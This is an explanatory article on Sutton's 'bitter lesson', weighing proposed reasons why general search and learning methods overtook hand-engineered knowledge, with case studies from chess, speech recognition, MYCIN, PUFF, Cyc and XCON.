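# Why General Methods Beat Engineered Knowledge in AI: The Proposed Explanations

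## The bitter lesson and what needs explaining

The bitter lesson is the claim that, in the history of artificial intelligence (AI), general methods that exploit growing computing power win in the long run over methods that rely on human knowledge of the task. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, proposed and named it in a short essay on his website on 13 March 2019. He shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

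Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looks back over 70 years of AI research and reports four observations:

1. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the added knowledge even holds back further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

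Sutton calls the lesson bitter because researchers favoured the approach that lost, which was centred on human understanding. His evidence is four short histories, from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He gives no error rates, playing strengths or figures for the computing that either side used.

### The terms

Sutton does not stop to define his terms, and some later disputes turn on them. These senses fit his usage:

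- *Compute* is the amount of calculation available to build or run a system. A machine that can examine 200 million chess positions a second has far more of it than one that can examine a thousand.
- *Search* means trying out possibilities and comparing where they lead. A chess program plays through a move, the replies to it and the answers to those replies, then picks the move with the best prospects.
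- *Learning* means that a system adjusts itself in response to data or experience. A program that plays against itself can raise its estimate of the positions that led to wins.
- A *general method* is a procedure, chiefly search or learning, that works across many tasks and improves as it gets more computation. AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, used one training procedure for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.
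- *Engineered knowledge* consists of facts, rules, features or structure about a particular task that people put into a system by hand. An example is a line of code that gives a rook extra credit for standing on a central file.

AI researchers distinguished general methods from those built on human knowledge before Sutton wrote the essay. In a September 2025 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, titled *Richard Sutton*, he recalled that researchers used to call search and learning "weak methods" because they drew only on general principles, while "strong" methods got their power from human knowledge of the task. He said the weak methods have since won completely.

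The word "general" describes the method, and the system it produces can still be narrow. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) illustrates this with protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape. It argues that as computing grows, people will need to know less about proteins to build such a system, but the system will still do better if it concentrates on proteins. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, is another example. Patel, relaying a remark by the philosopher Toby Ord, described it as a general framework for training specialized players, since DeepMind had to train a separate one for each game.

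The above definition of "engineered knowledge" is also limited, since it does not cover knowledge in training text written by people other than the system's builders. Anna Rogers (2026), who works on natural language processing, argues that Sutton's essay is clearly about the builders' own knowledge, which leaves open how to count the knowledge in such text.

### The four histories

In 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using massive, deep search on special hardware. The scientist and writer Michael Nielsen puts its peak speed at roughly 200 million positions a second, but adds that its builders also gave it a great deal of expert chess knowledge. Most computer-chess researchers had pursued methods based on human understanding of the game, and Sutton says they took the result badly. They said that brute force might have won this time, but that it was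 not a general strategy and not how people played chess.

Go followed about 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search by exploiting human knowledge or special features of the game. Sutton judges that all of it proved irrelevant, or worse, once others applied search effectively at scale. Learning also mattered. Programs learned a value function, which estimates how promising a position is, by playing against themselves.

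In the 1970s, DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of a chain of unseen states and estimate the probabilities from recordings. These entrants used much more computation, and they won. Over the following decades, statistical methods came to dominate all of language processing, and deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) later took speech recognition further in the same direction. Rogers illustrates the mood with speech researcher Frederick Jelinek's remark that his recognizer improved every time he fired a linguist.

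In computer vision, early researchers wrote programs that looked for edges, "generalized cylinders" (simple solids that stand for the parts of an object) or SIFT features (hand-designed descriptions of distinctive patches in an image). Deep networks learn their own features from images and perform much better. According to Sutton, they keep only convolution, which applies the same small filter across the image, and certain invariances. Both are still built-in structure, and he does not explain why they remained.

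No single technique succeeded in all four fields. Success in chess in 1997 came mainly from search, with little learning. Success in speech and vision came mainly from learning, and Go needed both. The four histories share the same order of events.

### A pattern, a cause and a piece of advice

Sutton's essay combines three claims. The first is that, in these fields, researchers who relied on human knowledge lost to researchers who relied on computation. The second is that the ultimate cause was the falling cost of computing. The third is that researchers should stop building in what people have discovered and build in only the "meta-methods" that let a system make its own discoveries. Some researchers accept the historical claim but reject the other two.

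*Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026), for example, describes a system for handling language that relies on grammar rules and formal logic, and concedes that this puts the work on the side Sutton warns against. It accepts his history in full but attributes the failure of earlier logical systems to annotation, the labelling of sentences by hand. Projects such as FrameNet and PropBank needed people to mark up the meaning of text, which was slow, expensive and inconsistent. On this account, the representations themselves were sound. If this is correct, Sutton's advice does not follow from his history, because a cheap enough source of annotation would make grammar and logic worth building in again.

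Nielsen has a different objection to the advice. He accepts that AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of each game, supports the historical claim, but he finds the word "ultimately" too vague. It could mean five years or a hundred, so the advice is little help to a researcher choosing a method for the next five or ten years. He treats the lesson as a heuristic to keep in mind, not a substitute for trying things out.

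Readers have also made the lesson stronger than it is. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers separates a "soft" reading, which is just the historical pattern, from a "hard" one, which says that scale is all anyone needs. She doubts that many language researchers seriously hold the hard reading. Parts of Sutton's essay do suggest it, such as the statement that leveraging computation is the only thing that matters in the long run. But Sutton also writes that the computation paid off once researchers had found a way to use it well, so people still had to invent the methods.

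Sutton has sounded less sure of the cause than of the pattern. When Patel asked why researchers could not start from human knowledge and add scalable methods afterwards, he replied that nothing made this bad in principle, but that in practice it had always turned out badly. He began to explain that people get locked in psychologically, then said he was speculating about the reason. Later he called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said that it need not hold for the next 70 years.

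The uncertainty about the cause matters because the advice to favor general methods depends on it. If general methods won because computing got cheaper, the advice weakens whenever computing stops getting cheaper. If they won because the world is too complex for anyone to write down, the advice holds at any price of computing. If researchers lost mainly because they were attached to their methods, a team disciplined enough to switch in time could safely start from human knowledge.

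### The causes in the essay

Sutton names at least five causes, scattered through the text, and does not say how they fit together.

Sutton says the ultimate reason is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, or more broadly the exponential fall in the cost of a unit of computation. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the people who wrote knowledge-heavy programs could buy the cheaper machines too. The fall in cost could favour general methods only if they gained more from each additional unit of computation.

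Another of his causes could explain the difference. He writes that adding human knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it less suited to general methods that leverage computation. He says this in one sentence and gives no example, but chess has a simple one. A program that has to check a long list of expert considerations at every position gets through fewer positions in the same time. He leaves open whether such effects are large enough, and whether they grow or shrink as machines get faster.

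Two further causes concern the researchers. First, they plan as if the available computation were constant. This is nearly true within a single project, and under that assumption human knowledge is one of the only ways to improve performance. But massively more computation becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, so relying on human knowledge can be sensible for each project and still wrong for the field. Second, people become psychologically committed to an approach they have already invested in. Sutton adds that time spent on one approach is time not spent on the other.

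The last cause Sutton gives is that the actual contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". Researchers have tried to give simple accounts of space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries, but he says all these things belong to an outside world whose complexity has no end. In his view, no hand-built account could capture that world, so a system has to find its own approximations. Unlike the other causes, this one does not depend on the price of computing. It would give a reason for engineered systems to stall even if computers had never improved, although it is not obvious that anything would have overtaken them without better computers. The argument also fits awkwardly with his remarks on vision, because convolution is a simple way of building in a symmetry, namely that an object remains the same object when it moves across the picture.

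### What an explanation has to cover

A good explanation must account for the early win, the plateau, the overtaking and the repetition across fields. Most of the causes above account for only some of these.

The early success of engineered knowledge rules out the simplest explanation, that expert knowledge was useless. But Sutton gives less evidence for this early success than for any other stage. His histories describe early effort, but none of them reports a contest in which engineered knowledge beat a general method of the same date. Nielsen guesses that an attempt at AlphaZero's approach in 1997 would have lost heavily to Deep Blue, though he says he has no evidence for this. If he is right, the same general method went from a poor choice to an excellent one in two decades, and an explanation should identify what changed.

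Sutton's third observation contains two claims that may need separate explanations. The first is that a system plateaus, meaning that its builders get less and less improvement from adding rules or using a faster machine. The second is that the added knowledge holds back progress, so the field moves more slowly than it would have without it. Researchers' habits and loyalties might well explain the field's slower progress, but they cannot explain why a program stopped improving while its builders were still working hard on it. The cause of that must lie in the method, the task or the difficulty of getting knowledge out of experts.

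An explanation of why general methods overtook engineered knowledge has to show why they gained more from machines that both sides could buy. It should also account for when this happened. According to Sutton, computation grew massively in little more than the length of a research project, yet success in Go came 20 years after success in chess, and the change in language processing took decades. So the timing depends not only on the supply of computing but also on the size of the problem and on when somebody works out how to use the machines.

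The pattern looks like more than a run of accidents because it recurred in different fields. Expert knowledge of pawn structure has little in common with expert knowledge of the vocal tract or the edges of objects, and the winning techniques also differed. A cause peculiar to one field can therefore explain only one case. As Rogers points out, a program can generate its own data in a game without human effort, while somebody has to write every text. This helps explain what happened in Go, but not in speech recognition, where the winning programs had to learn from recordings of people talking.

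## Knowledge that experts cannot put into words

One proposed reason why engineered systems stall is that the experts behind them could not say what they knew. The argument goes like this:

1. Skilled people rely largely on knowledge that they cannot state.
2. An engineered system contains only what somebody has stated.
3. It therefore lacks much of the skill.
4. A system that learns from examples of skilled work does not need the statement, so it can acquire what the engineered system lacks.

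If the premises hold, this explains why engineered knowledge succeeds early and then plateaus. Experts can state some of what they know, so engineered knowledge would do well at first, but progress would slow once engineers had collected that part. A faster machine would not help much, since it would only apply the same incomplete rules more quickly. This explanation does not depend on the price of computing, although the learning system may need a great deal of computing to learn from its examples.

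### Tacit knowledge and Polanyi's paradox

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave this kind of knowledge its usual name, tacit knowledge. In 1966 he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". The economist Michael Piore, in *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate*, lists riding a bicycle and recognizing a face among Polanyi's examples. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd, but few could write a description that would let a stranger do the same.

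Polanyi also gives the example of driving, and says that thorough schooling in the theory of the motorcar cannot replace a driver's skill. Engineers have a good theory of the car, but a person cannot work through it while taking a bend. A computer might be able to, so an adequate theory could be all it needs. Recognizing faces is different because nobody had an adequate theory of it to give a computer.

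In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, the economist David Autor (2014) gave the name "Polanyi's paradox" to the fact that our tacit knowledge of how the world works often exceeds our explicit understanding. He argued that much of the history of computerization follows from it, because programmers could automate a task only if they could write down its rules. Autor uses this to explain why employment grew both in well-paid jobs that require a lot of education and in badly paid jobs that require little. The clerical and factory routines in between were easier to turn into rules, and so to automate.

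Autor describes machine learning as an attempt to overcome the paradox by having a machine infer, from human examples, the rules that people apply without understanding them. The argument does not require that such rules exist, because a face recognizer only has to produce the right name, whether or not it works the way a person does.

A learning system can sometimes do without human examples if it has a reliable test of success. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, using the result of each game to judge what had worked. Search can also make up for missing knowledge. Deep Blue's builders could not extract everything a grandmaster senses about a position, but their machine could look much further ahead.

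Speech recognition fits the argument less well. The researchers who lost there had plenty of explicit knowledge, but there was no scientific theory good enough to reproduce what a listener does, and better interviews with skilled listeners would not have supplied one. Piore similarly says that linguists can describe language with a grammar and a vocabulary, but that it does not reduce to these and native speakers do not usually learn it by studying them.

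### How engineers got rules out of experts

The people who built expert systems, programs that reason with rules from human specialists, knew about this difficulty. In the 1970s, a group at Stanford developed MYCIN, one of the best-known expert systems, to advise doctors on serious bacterial infections. Each of its rules was an "if... then..." statement with a number showing how strongly the evidence supported the conclusion.

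In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Edward Feigenbaum (1977) describes how his Stanford group built PUFF, a system that diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests. They removed MYCIN's rules about infections and kept its inference engine, the part that combines rules to reach a conclusion. The engine worked backwards from a possible diagnosis, looking for rules that would establish it and checking whether their conditions held. Some of those conditions were conclusions of other rules, so the engine repeated the process until it reached the measurements.

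To write the new rules, the engineers worked intensively with a lung physiologist at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. They chose 100 cases that covered the range of diseases and extracted rules from them with the physiologist's help. After adding each rule, they ran the program on more cases and reviewed the results with the physiologist, who was sometimes surprised or frustrated by gaps and inconsistencies in the rules, and by wrong diagnoses that followed logically from them. The engineers revised the rules until they had removed most of these problems.

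They ended up with 55 rules. Rule 31 applies when a patient meets four conditions:

- The airways are at least mildly obstructed.
- There is at least a mild defect in diffusion, the passage of gas between the lungs and the blood.
- Total lung capacity is at least 110% of the predicted value.
- The proportion of air that stays in the lungs after the patient breathes out is at least 10 points above the predicted value.

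PUFF then concludes, with a strength of 0.9 out of 1, that the patient's obstructive disease is emphysema.

Feigenbaum says that no medical textbook recorded these rules. The engineers tested them on 150 new cases, and PUFF agreed with expert diagnoses in about 90% to 100% of them, depending on the disease and on whether a one-degree difference in severity counted as agreement. All this took less than 50 hours of the expert's time.

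Feigenbaum accepted something close to Polanyi's view. He wrote that experts keep much of their knowledge private because they are unable to share it, and that an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing." But in his experience, a second person could uncover this knowledge through painstaking analysis, as long as the expert was working on many specific problems. PUFF is decent evidence for this, although its task was a favourable one. An instrument had already turned the patient's breathing into a short list of numbers, so the expert never had to explain how to see or hear anything.

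In a 1980 report, Feigenbaum called knowledge acquisition the critical bottleneck in AI, because engineers had to extract the knowledge by hand, from one specialist at a time. Fifty hours produced only 55 rules, all about one set of lung tests. The lung system could reuse MYCIN's engine but needed new rules, because MYCIN's rules covered infections. A broader project such as Cyc, which set out to write down common sense, would have to repeat this work across a vast number of subjects.

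Feigenbaum's group had also tried to get past the bottleneck with machine learning. In 1965 he and his colleagues had begun DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of a molecule from its mass spectrum, a record of the fragments an instrument breaks it into. DENDRAL needed rules about which bonds tend to break. A companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, compared molecules of known structure with their spectra and searched for rules that would account for the fragments. It recovered some rules that chemists had already published and found new ones for a few related families of molecules.

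The choice between learning and engineered knowledge was less stark at the time than it can look now. Meta-DENDRAL learned rules from data, but chemists had supplied its vocabulary of atoms and bonds and limited the kinds of breakage it should consider. It could save an expert the work of stating each rule, but it could not discover anything that its builders' terms could not express.

### How well people describe their own thinking

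The argument also needs evidence that people are bad at explaining their own judgements, and Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected a good deal of it in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one study, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered when asked.

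They also discuss a problem-solving experiment that the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie them together, but the cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they then typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned his hint. Maier had first shown some of them a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of these people said it had helped them and denied that the real hint had played any part.

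Nisbett and Wilson think that people in such situations give whichever cause seems plausible, without looking back at their own reasoning. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this idea by having participants read a long file about a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied five details, including whether the file described her as attractive, whether she had superb academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants then judged her and reported how much each detail had influenced them.

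When the participants judged her intelligence, their reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects of the details (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). The correlation was −0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for how sympathetic they thought she would be, and 0.11 for how flexible. Other people, who had not seen the file and only predicted what such details would do, were about as accurate on every judgement, so the participants' access to their own minds seems to have given them no advantage.

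An expert who gives a plausible reason in place of the real one causes a knowledge engineer more trouble than an expert who gives none. The engineer turns that reason into a false rule, which may look more convincing than a true one would. When an expert only leaves out a step, tests on new cases may expose the gap.

Most of these participants were students or shoppers. The paper's nearest evidence on professionals comes from studies of stockbrokers and clinical psychologists. Researchers statistically estimated how much weight each person had given to indicators such as a company's growth potential, and compared this with the weight the person reported. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed these studies in 1971 and found serious discrepancies wherever the comparison was possible. Nisbett and Wilson were more impressed that the two sets of weights matched at all, which they attributed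 to training, because both professions teach explicit rules about what should count. If they are right, professionals describe their judgement most accurately where an engineer could have found the rules in a textbook.

Other psychologists have disputed the broader conclusion about introspection. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better. They also say their studies do not show that people could never report accurately, for example if someone interrupted them during a judgement and told them to pay attention to it. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls their review of earlier research selective and argues that their data do not hold up after allowing for demand characteristics, the cues from which participants guess what an experimenter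 expects. Critics who reanalysed the job-applicant experiment found evidence that participants had some access to their own mental processes.

Research on surgeons is closer to a knowledge engineer's situation. With years of practice, the steps of a procedure blend together and surgeons perform them with little conscious attention, so they tend to leave steps out when they explain it. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured how much three experts left out when they taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers filmed the lessons and compared the transcripts with a full list of 46 steps, compiled with the help of three other surgeons.

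| Type of step | Steps on the list | Average number omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

The researchers then used cognitive task analysis, a structured interview that draws out each action and the decisions behind it. The experts described an average of 20 of the 46 steps before any prompting and 31 with it. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* reports a similar result. It compared three methods of getting surgeons to describe how to insert a shunt into the femoral artery in the thigh, and cognitive task analysis gave a description about 70% more complete.

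The cricothyrotomy figures come from only three experts, and the figures for decisions cover only five steps. The researchers built their list of steps from interviews, so it could not include knowledge that no surgeon was able to put into words. The study therefore shows only that experts leave out a great deal that they or their colleagues could have said. Feigenbaum had reported much the same about his own experts, and he still built useful systems from what they told him.

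### Three obstacles that are easy to confuse

An engineered system might lack its experts' knowledge for three different reasons: the experts may be unable to state it, they may be able to state it only slowly and with help, or they may disagree about what it is.

Face recognition is the clearest case of knowledge that people cannot state. Interviewing people for longer would not have produced a working set of rules. Yet such knowledge can still exist in writing. Piore wonders whether anyone could codify tacit knowledge and, if so, whether anyone could understand the result scientifically. A trained neural network suggests that the answer can be yes to the first question and no to the second. Its numerical settings are a complete written procedure for recognizing faces, but nobody could have dictated them and nobody can read them as an explanation.

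Slow extraction makes an engineered system more expensive to build, but it does not by itself limit what the system could eventually contain. PUFF's engineers and the researchers who interviewed surgeons both largely overcame the problem, and more money or better interviewing would have taken them further. Slowness still matters, because a slow method can lose out to a faster one, and expert hours do not get cheaper the way computing does.

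Disagreement between experts is a separate problem. PUFF's engineers largely avoided it by relying on one physiologist. With several, they would have had to choose between conflicting rules or combine them. A learning system has the same problem if people supply its examples. When two doctors label the same scan differently, the system learns from conflicting labels, although it can estimate how often each answer occurs. It has a clear advantage only when a later event, such as the result of a game, shows who was right.

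Knowledge that people cannot state is the only one of the three that limits engineered systems in principle, and it is the hardest to measure. None of the experiments above shows how much of a skill consists of such knowledge. The best evidence is indirect and comes from vision, where decades of work by capable people did not produce rules as good as the features that networks later learned from images. This is strong evidence about perception but little evidence about medicine or chemistry, where engineers had more success getting specialists to state useful rules.

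### Knowledge that people do have in explicit form

In *Polanyi's Revenge*, an essay in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati accepts the argument about tacit knowledge but objects to what researchers have concluded from it. He was responding in part to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who in his 2019 Turing Award lecture jokingly contrasted learning with "intelligent design", in which people give a computer knowledge about the task. Kambhampati agrees that engineered knowledge failed in face recognition because people have no conscious theory of how they recognise faces. He adds that learning succeeded only once the internet had made labelled images, voices and text plentiful. This helps explain the timing of the change, which tacit knowledge alone cannot explain because people were no better at describing faces in 1970 than in 2010.

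He objects that many tasks are not like this, because people have explicit theories of some things and designed others themselves. He sees no reason to withhold such knowledge from a machine and make it learn the same thing from examples. His example is companies that turn their standard operating procedures into data so that a system can learn the procedures from it. A new employee who insisted on working out the procedures by watching colleagues, instead of reading them, would be very inefficient.

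Company procedures are a strong example, and not only because of efficiency. A written procedure sets out what employees should do. A system that learns only from examples of their work cannot distinguish correct practice from the mistakes and shortcuts those examples include.

Kambhampati's other main example, Rubik's Cube, is less convincing. He criticizes researchers for training a system on billions of examples when they could have given it the puzzle's simple rules. But a program can generate billions of scrambled cubes only if it already contains the rules for turning them. It still has to learn how to solve the puzzle, which the rules do not specify. Similarly, AlphaZero was given the rules of Go but had to learn how to play well. General methods can use exact rules, and the bitter lesson applies instead to advice about how to do the task well, which is usually incomplete.

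Kambhampati also considers a reply, which he calls the asymptotic argument. Human brains are networks of neurons, yet people developed shared concepts and learned to pass on explicit knowledge, so systems that start with nothing but learning might eventually do the same. He answers "Perhaps," but thinks AI was still far from that point when he wrote, and that the refusal to use explicit knowledge was already doing harm. Systems that form their own representations are hard for people to interpret and can pick up the wrong cues. He cites a commercially approved melanoma detector that could easily be misled by surgical skin markings next to harmless moles.

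Part of this answer is out of date, because language models now accept written instructions, and a company can give one its operating procedures as a document. Models acquired this ability mainly through learning, roughly as the asymptotic argument predicted, although they learned it from text in which people had already made a great deal of knowledge explicit. This development also supports Kambhampati's practical point, because companies that want a model to follow a procedure generally find it useful to tell it the procedure.

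His answer is also compatible with Sutton's historical claim, since that claim concerns the long run and Kambhampati is mostly concerned with the drawbacks of waiting for it. But it weakens the inference from the history to Sutton's advice. If engineered systems failed because experts could not state what they knew, researchers have no reason to leave out knowledge that experts can state, yet Sutton's advice covers that knowledge too. Chess players can state many sound principles, and programs that relied on them still fell behind. Tacit knowledge cannot explain why the knowledge experts can state should lose its value.

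## A world too large and changeable to write down

Even if experts could state everything they knew, encoding that knowledge by hand might still fail. There may be too many facts to enter, most useful rules have exceptions that nobody can list in full, and the facts can change while engineers are still writing them down. An engineered system could therefore stall even if every entry was correct when written.

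### Rare cases

The number of facts matters because rare situations add up. Imagine a task with a million kinds of situation whose frequency is proportional to 1/rank, so that the second commonest kind occurs half as often as the commonest, and the thousandth a thousandth as often. Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow this pattern. Suppose an engineer writes one rule for each kind, starting with the commonest. After k rules, the share of events covered is

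(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/k) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/1,000,000).

The sum up to k is close to ln k + 0.58, so the denominator is about 14.4. Multiplying k by ten adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the numerator. That is 16% of the denominator, so each tenfold increase in effort adds about 16 percentage points.

| Rules written | Events covered | Rules per extra percentage point since the previous row |
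|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% | 19 |
| 10,000 | 68% | 560 |
| 100,000 | 84% | 5,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 56,000 |

The engineer makes quick progress at first and then very little, while working as hard and as well as before.

The result of this illustration depends heavily on how fast the frequencies fall. If they were inversely proportional to the square of the rank, the first 1,000 rules would cover more than 99.9% of events, and rules written by hand would be nearly enough.

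Rare cases are also a problem for a system that learns. The 100,000th most common kind of situation occurs about once in 1.4 million events, so there is roughly an even chance that a system trained on a million recorded events has no example of it. Learning is better only if recording more events takes less work than writing more rules, or if the system can handle a new case by its resemblance to familiar ones. A well-chosen general rule can also cover cases its author never thought of.

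### Exceptions that nobody can list in advance

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, used the term "qualification problem" for the impossibility of listing every condition that must hold for a rule to be true. One of his examples was crossing a river in a rowing boat, which works only if the boat has oars, the oars are unbroken and fit the boat, the boat does not leak, and so on. However long the list gets, somebody can think of another condition, so a program that had to check them all would hardly ever manage to cross the river.

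This is different from the problem of tacit knowledge, because anyone can state an exception such as "a boat with a hole in it is no use." But people usually think of such exceptions only when one comes up.

Chess has the same difficulty even though its rules are short and fixed. A rook is generally worth more on a file (a column of the board) with no pawns in its way. Nielsen quotes Deep Blue's builders describing an exception they added, which gives the rook about half the credit for an open file if the blocking pawn might be able to capture an enemy pawn. This exception was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match against Kasparov. Deep Blue evaluated positions with roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from experts' analysis of games its predecessors had lost.

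One partial remedy is to treat rules as defaults, which hold unless something indicates otherwise. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat took this approach in Cyc, his project to write down common sense. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) gives the example that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. However, hearts can be visible during heart surgery, and nobody can see noses in total darkness. Cyc's staff therefore assigned each assertion to one or more contexts, each with its own assumptions, such as that there is enough light and that people are sighted and more or less healthy. When assertions conflicted, the program compared the arguments for and against a conclusion.

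Cyc's developers originally gave each assertion a numerical certainty, much as MYCIN's developers had. This became unmanageable once dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, so the developers switched to statements such as "Assertion A is less likely than Assertion B".

With defaults, engineers don't have to attach every exception to every rule. But somebody still has to write the context for surgery, and the program has to recognize when that context applies.

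### Cyc

Lenat started Cyc in 1984 with Mary Shepherd. He wanted to give a computer the knowledge that writers leave out because every reader already has it. For example, half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. He described Cyc as an expert system whose domain was all everyday objects and actions.

He argued for doing this by hand because language understanding and common sense depend on each other. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", the word "they" means the police. If "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. A reader can tell only by knowing something about police and demonstrators. Lenat concluded that a program could not pick up such facts by reading, since it would need them to read. He thought machine learning faced the same obstacle, because "learning occurs at the fringe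 of what one already knows."

People would therefore have to write the first million or so assertions. Lenat never planned to write down the whole world by hand. He expected these assertions to "prime the pump", so that from the mid-1990s the system could acquire further knowledge by reading and learning. He says that he and Shepherd knew they had little chance of success but saw no alternative.

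Cyc's staff wrote assertions in a formal language that extended predicate calculus, the standard logic for statements about "every" and "some". By 1995 the project had taken about 100 person-years of work and contained about 100,000 concepts and a million handwritten assertions.

Lenat warned against reading much into the number of assertions in Cyc. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, so its staff could have written a million rules such as "Surgeons are rarely masons". Instead, they wrote roughly a thousand rules such as "Surgeons are doctors", plus one general rule that two professions are probably independent unless one is a specialization of the other.

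In *Obituary for Cyc*, Yuxi Liu (2025) puts Cyc's eventual size at about 30 million assertions, which took 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That is a little under $7 per assertion and about 15,000 assertions per person per year, compared with about 10,000 on Lenat's 1995 figures. The two counts may not be comparable, but they suggest that the people entering knowledge became only modestly faster. Liu judges that the project failed, because Lenat repeatedly predicted a breakthrough that never came.

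Cyc's failure fits the argument that the world has too many facts to write down. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), a company called Lucid was using Cyc to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window." Lucid had to add new information to the knowledge base for this, even after three decades of work on general knowledge. This evidence is only suggestive, because most software needs some adaptation for a new customer.

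Cyc could also have failed because it could not make good use of the facts it had. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, recalls that Lenat at first seemed to think the main problem was searching for correct inferences. Lenat says the developers eventually traded completeness of inference for efficiency and a more expressive language, accepting that the program would miss some conclusions that followed from its assertions. If inference was the main weakness, more facts could have made things worse by giving the program more to search through, and faster computers would have helped.

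Another explanation is that Lenat's premise was wrong. Language models learned from text without first being given a million handwritten assertions, and they now routinely resolve pronouns like the one in his police example. But they needed more text and computing power than anyone had in 1984, so his pessimism about the methods of the time was reasonable. Cycorp, the company that ran the project, also kept most of the system private, so outside researchers had little chance to test or improve it. A single project with one leader and one design is not enough evidence to separate these causes.

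### XCON

XCON had a much narrower job than Cyc and did it well. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold VAX computers with many options, and a typical machine had about 90 components. In 1978 DEC and a group under John McDermott at Carnegie Mellon University began work on XCON, at first called R1, to check customers' orders. The program added or substituted parts until an order was complete and consistent, then produced diagrams of how the components fitted together.

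In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) report that three earlier attempts to automate this job had failed. They partly blame conventional programming, which made it hard to see how the pieces of the system interacted or to change them as DEC learned more. Separate, explicit rules were an improvement. The first prototype, tested in 1980, had about 750 rules and a database of some 4,000 parts. It kept making mistakes, and DEC almost cancelled the project three times.

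After more than 50 person-years of work, XCON had about 3,500 rules and configured over 97% of orders for VAX-11 systems. It was quicker and more accurate than the previous process. This brought DEC a significant financial benefit, because customers paid only once their machines were working and a missing part could delay payment.

Bobrow and colleagues also explain why the developers added about 2,500 rules to the original system. Nearly half of these filled gaps in the original rules by refining knowledge the program already had. The rest were added because the job grew, with 35% dealing with new types of computer and about 15% extending the task to matters such as laying out cables.

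The rules also kept changing. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reported that XCON had 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or about 12 every working day. They found its performance satisfactory, but it was becoming harder to change, so DEC was writing a successor in a new language, RIME, to make maintenance easier.

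Better tools could reduce that effort. In 1993, Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues described PROSE, a system they had built to configure telephone equipment at AT&T, in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*. Some of these products changed almost as fast as DEC's. The engineers described each product in a language called C-Classic, which detected many contradictions automatically. For PROSE's first product, specifications prepared by hand had generally taken 7 to 14 days to reach the factory, while PROSE could send a valid order at the push of a button. The developers were judging their own system, but their account suggests that engineered knowledge can still work when products change rapidly, though it takes more effort.

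A learning system would not obviously have done better at this job. When a company releases a new part, its engineers already know where the part fits, but there are no past orders containing it to learn from. Marketing staff at AT&T had imposed some of the restrictions, so even a perfect understanding of the equipment would not have revealed them. Learning has the advantage in handling change only when data about the change arrives before somebody can write a rule for it.

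### The big world hypothesis

In 2024 Khurram Javed and Sutton published a more general version of the argument, called the big world hypothesis. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), which summarizes an earlier talk at the University of Alberta, defines it as the idea that for many problems, the world is multiple orders of magnitude larger than the agent, the system that observes and acts in it. Even with unlimited data, such an agent cannot represent the best policy (its rule for choosing actions) or the corresponding value function.

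Such an agent has to rely on approximations, and the best approximation depends on where the agent is. A walker who can carry only one sheet of paper would do better to keep redrawing a detailed map of the surrounding area than to carry a crude map of the whole country. Similarly, an agent in a big world should keep learning, even if the laws of that world never change.

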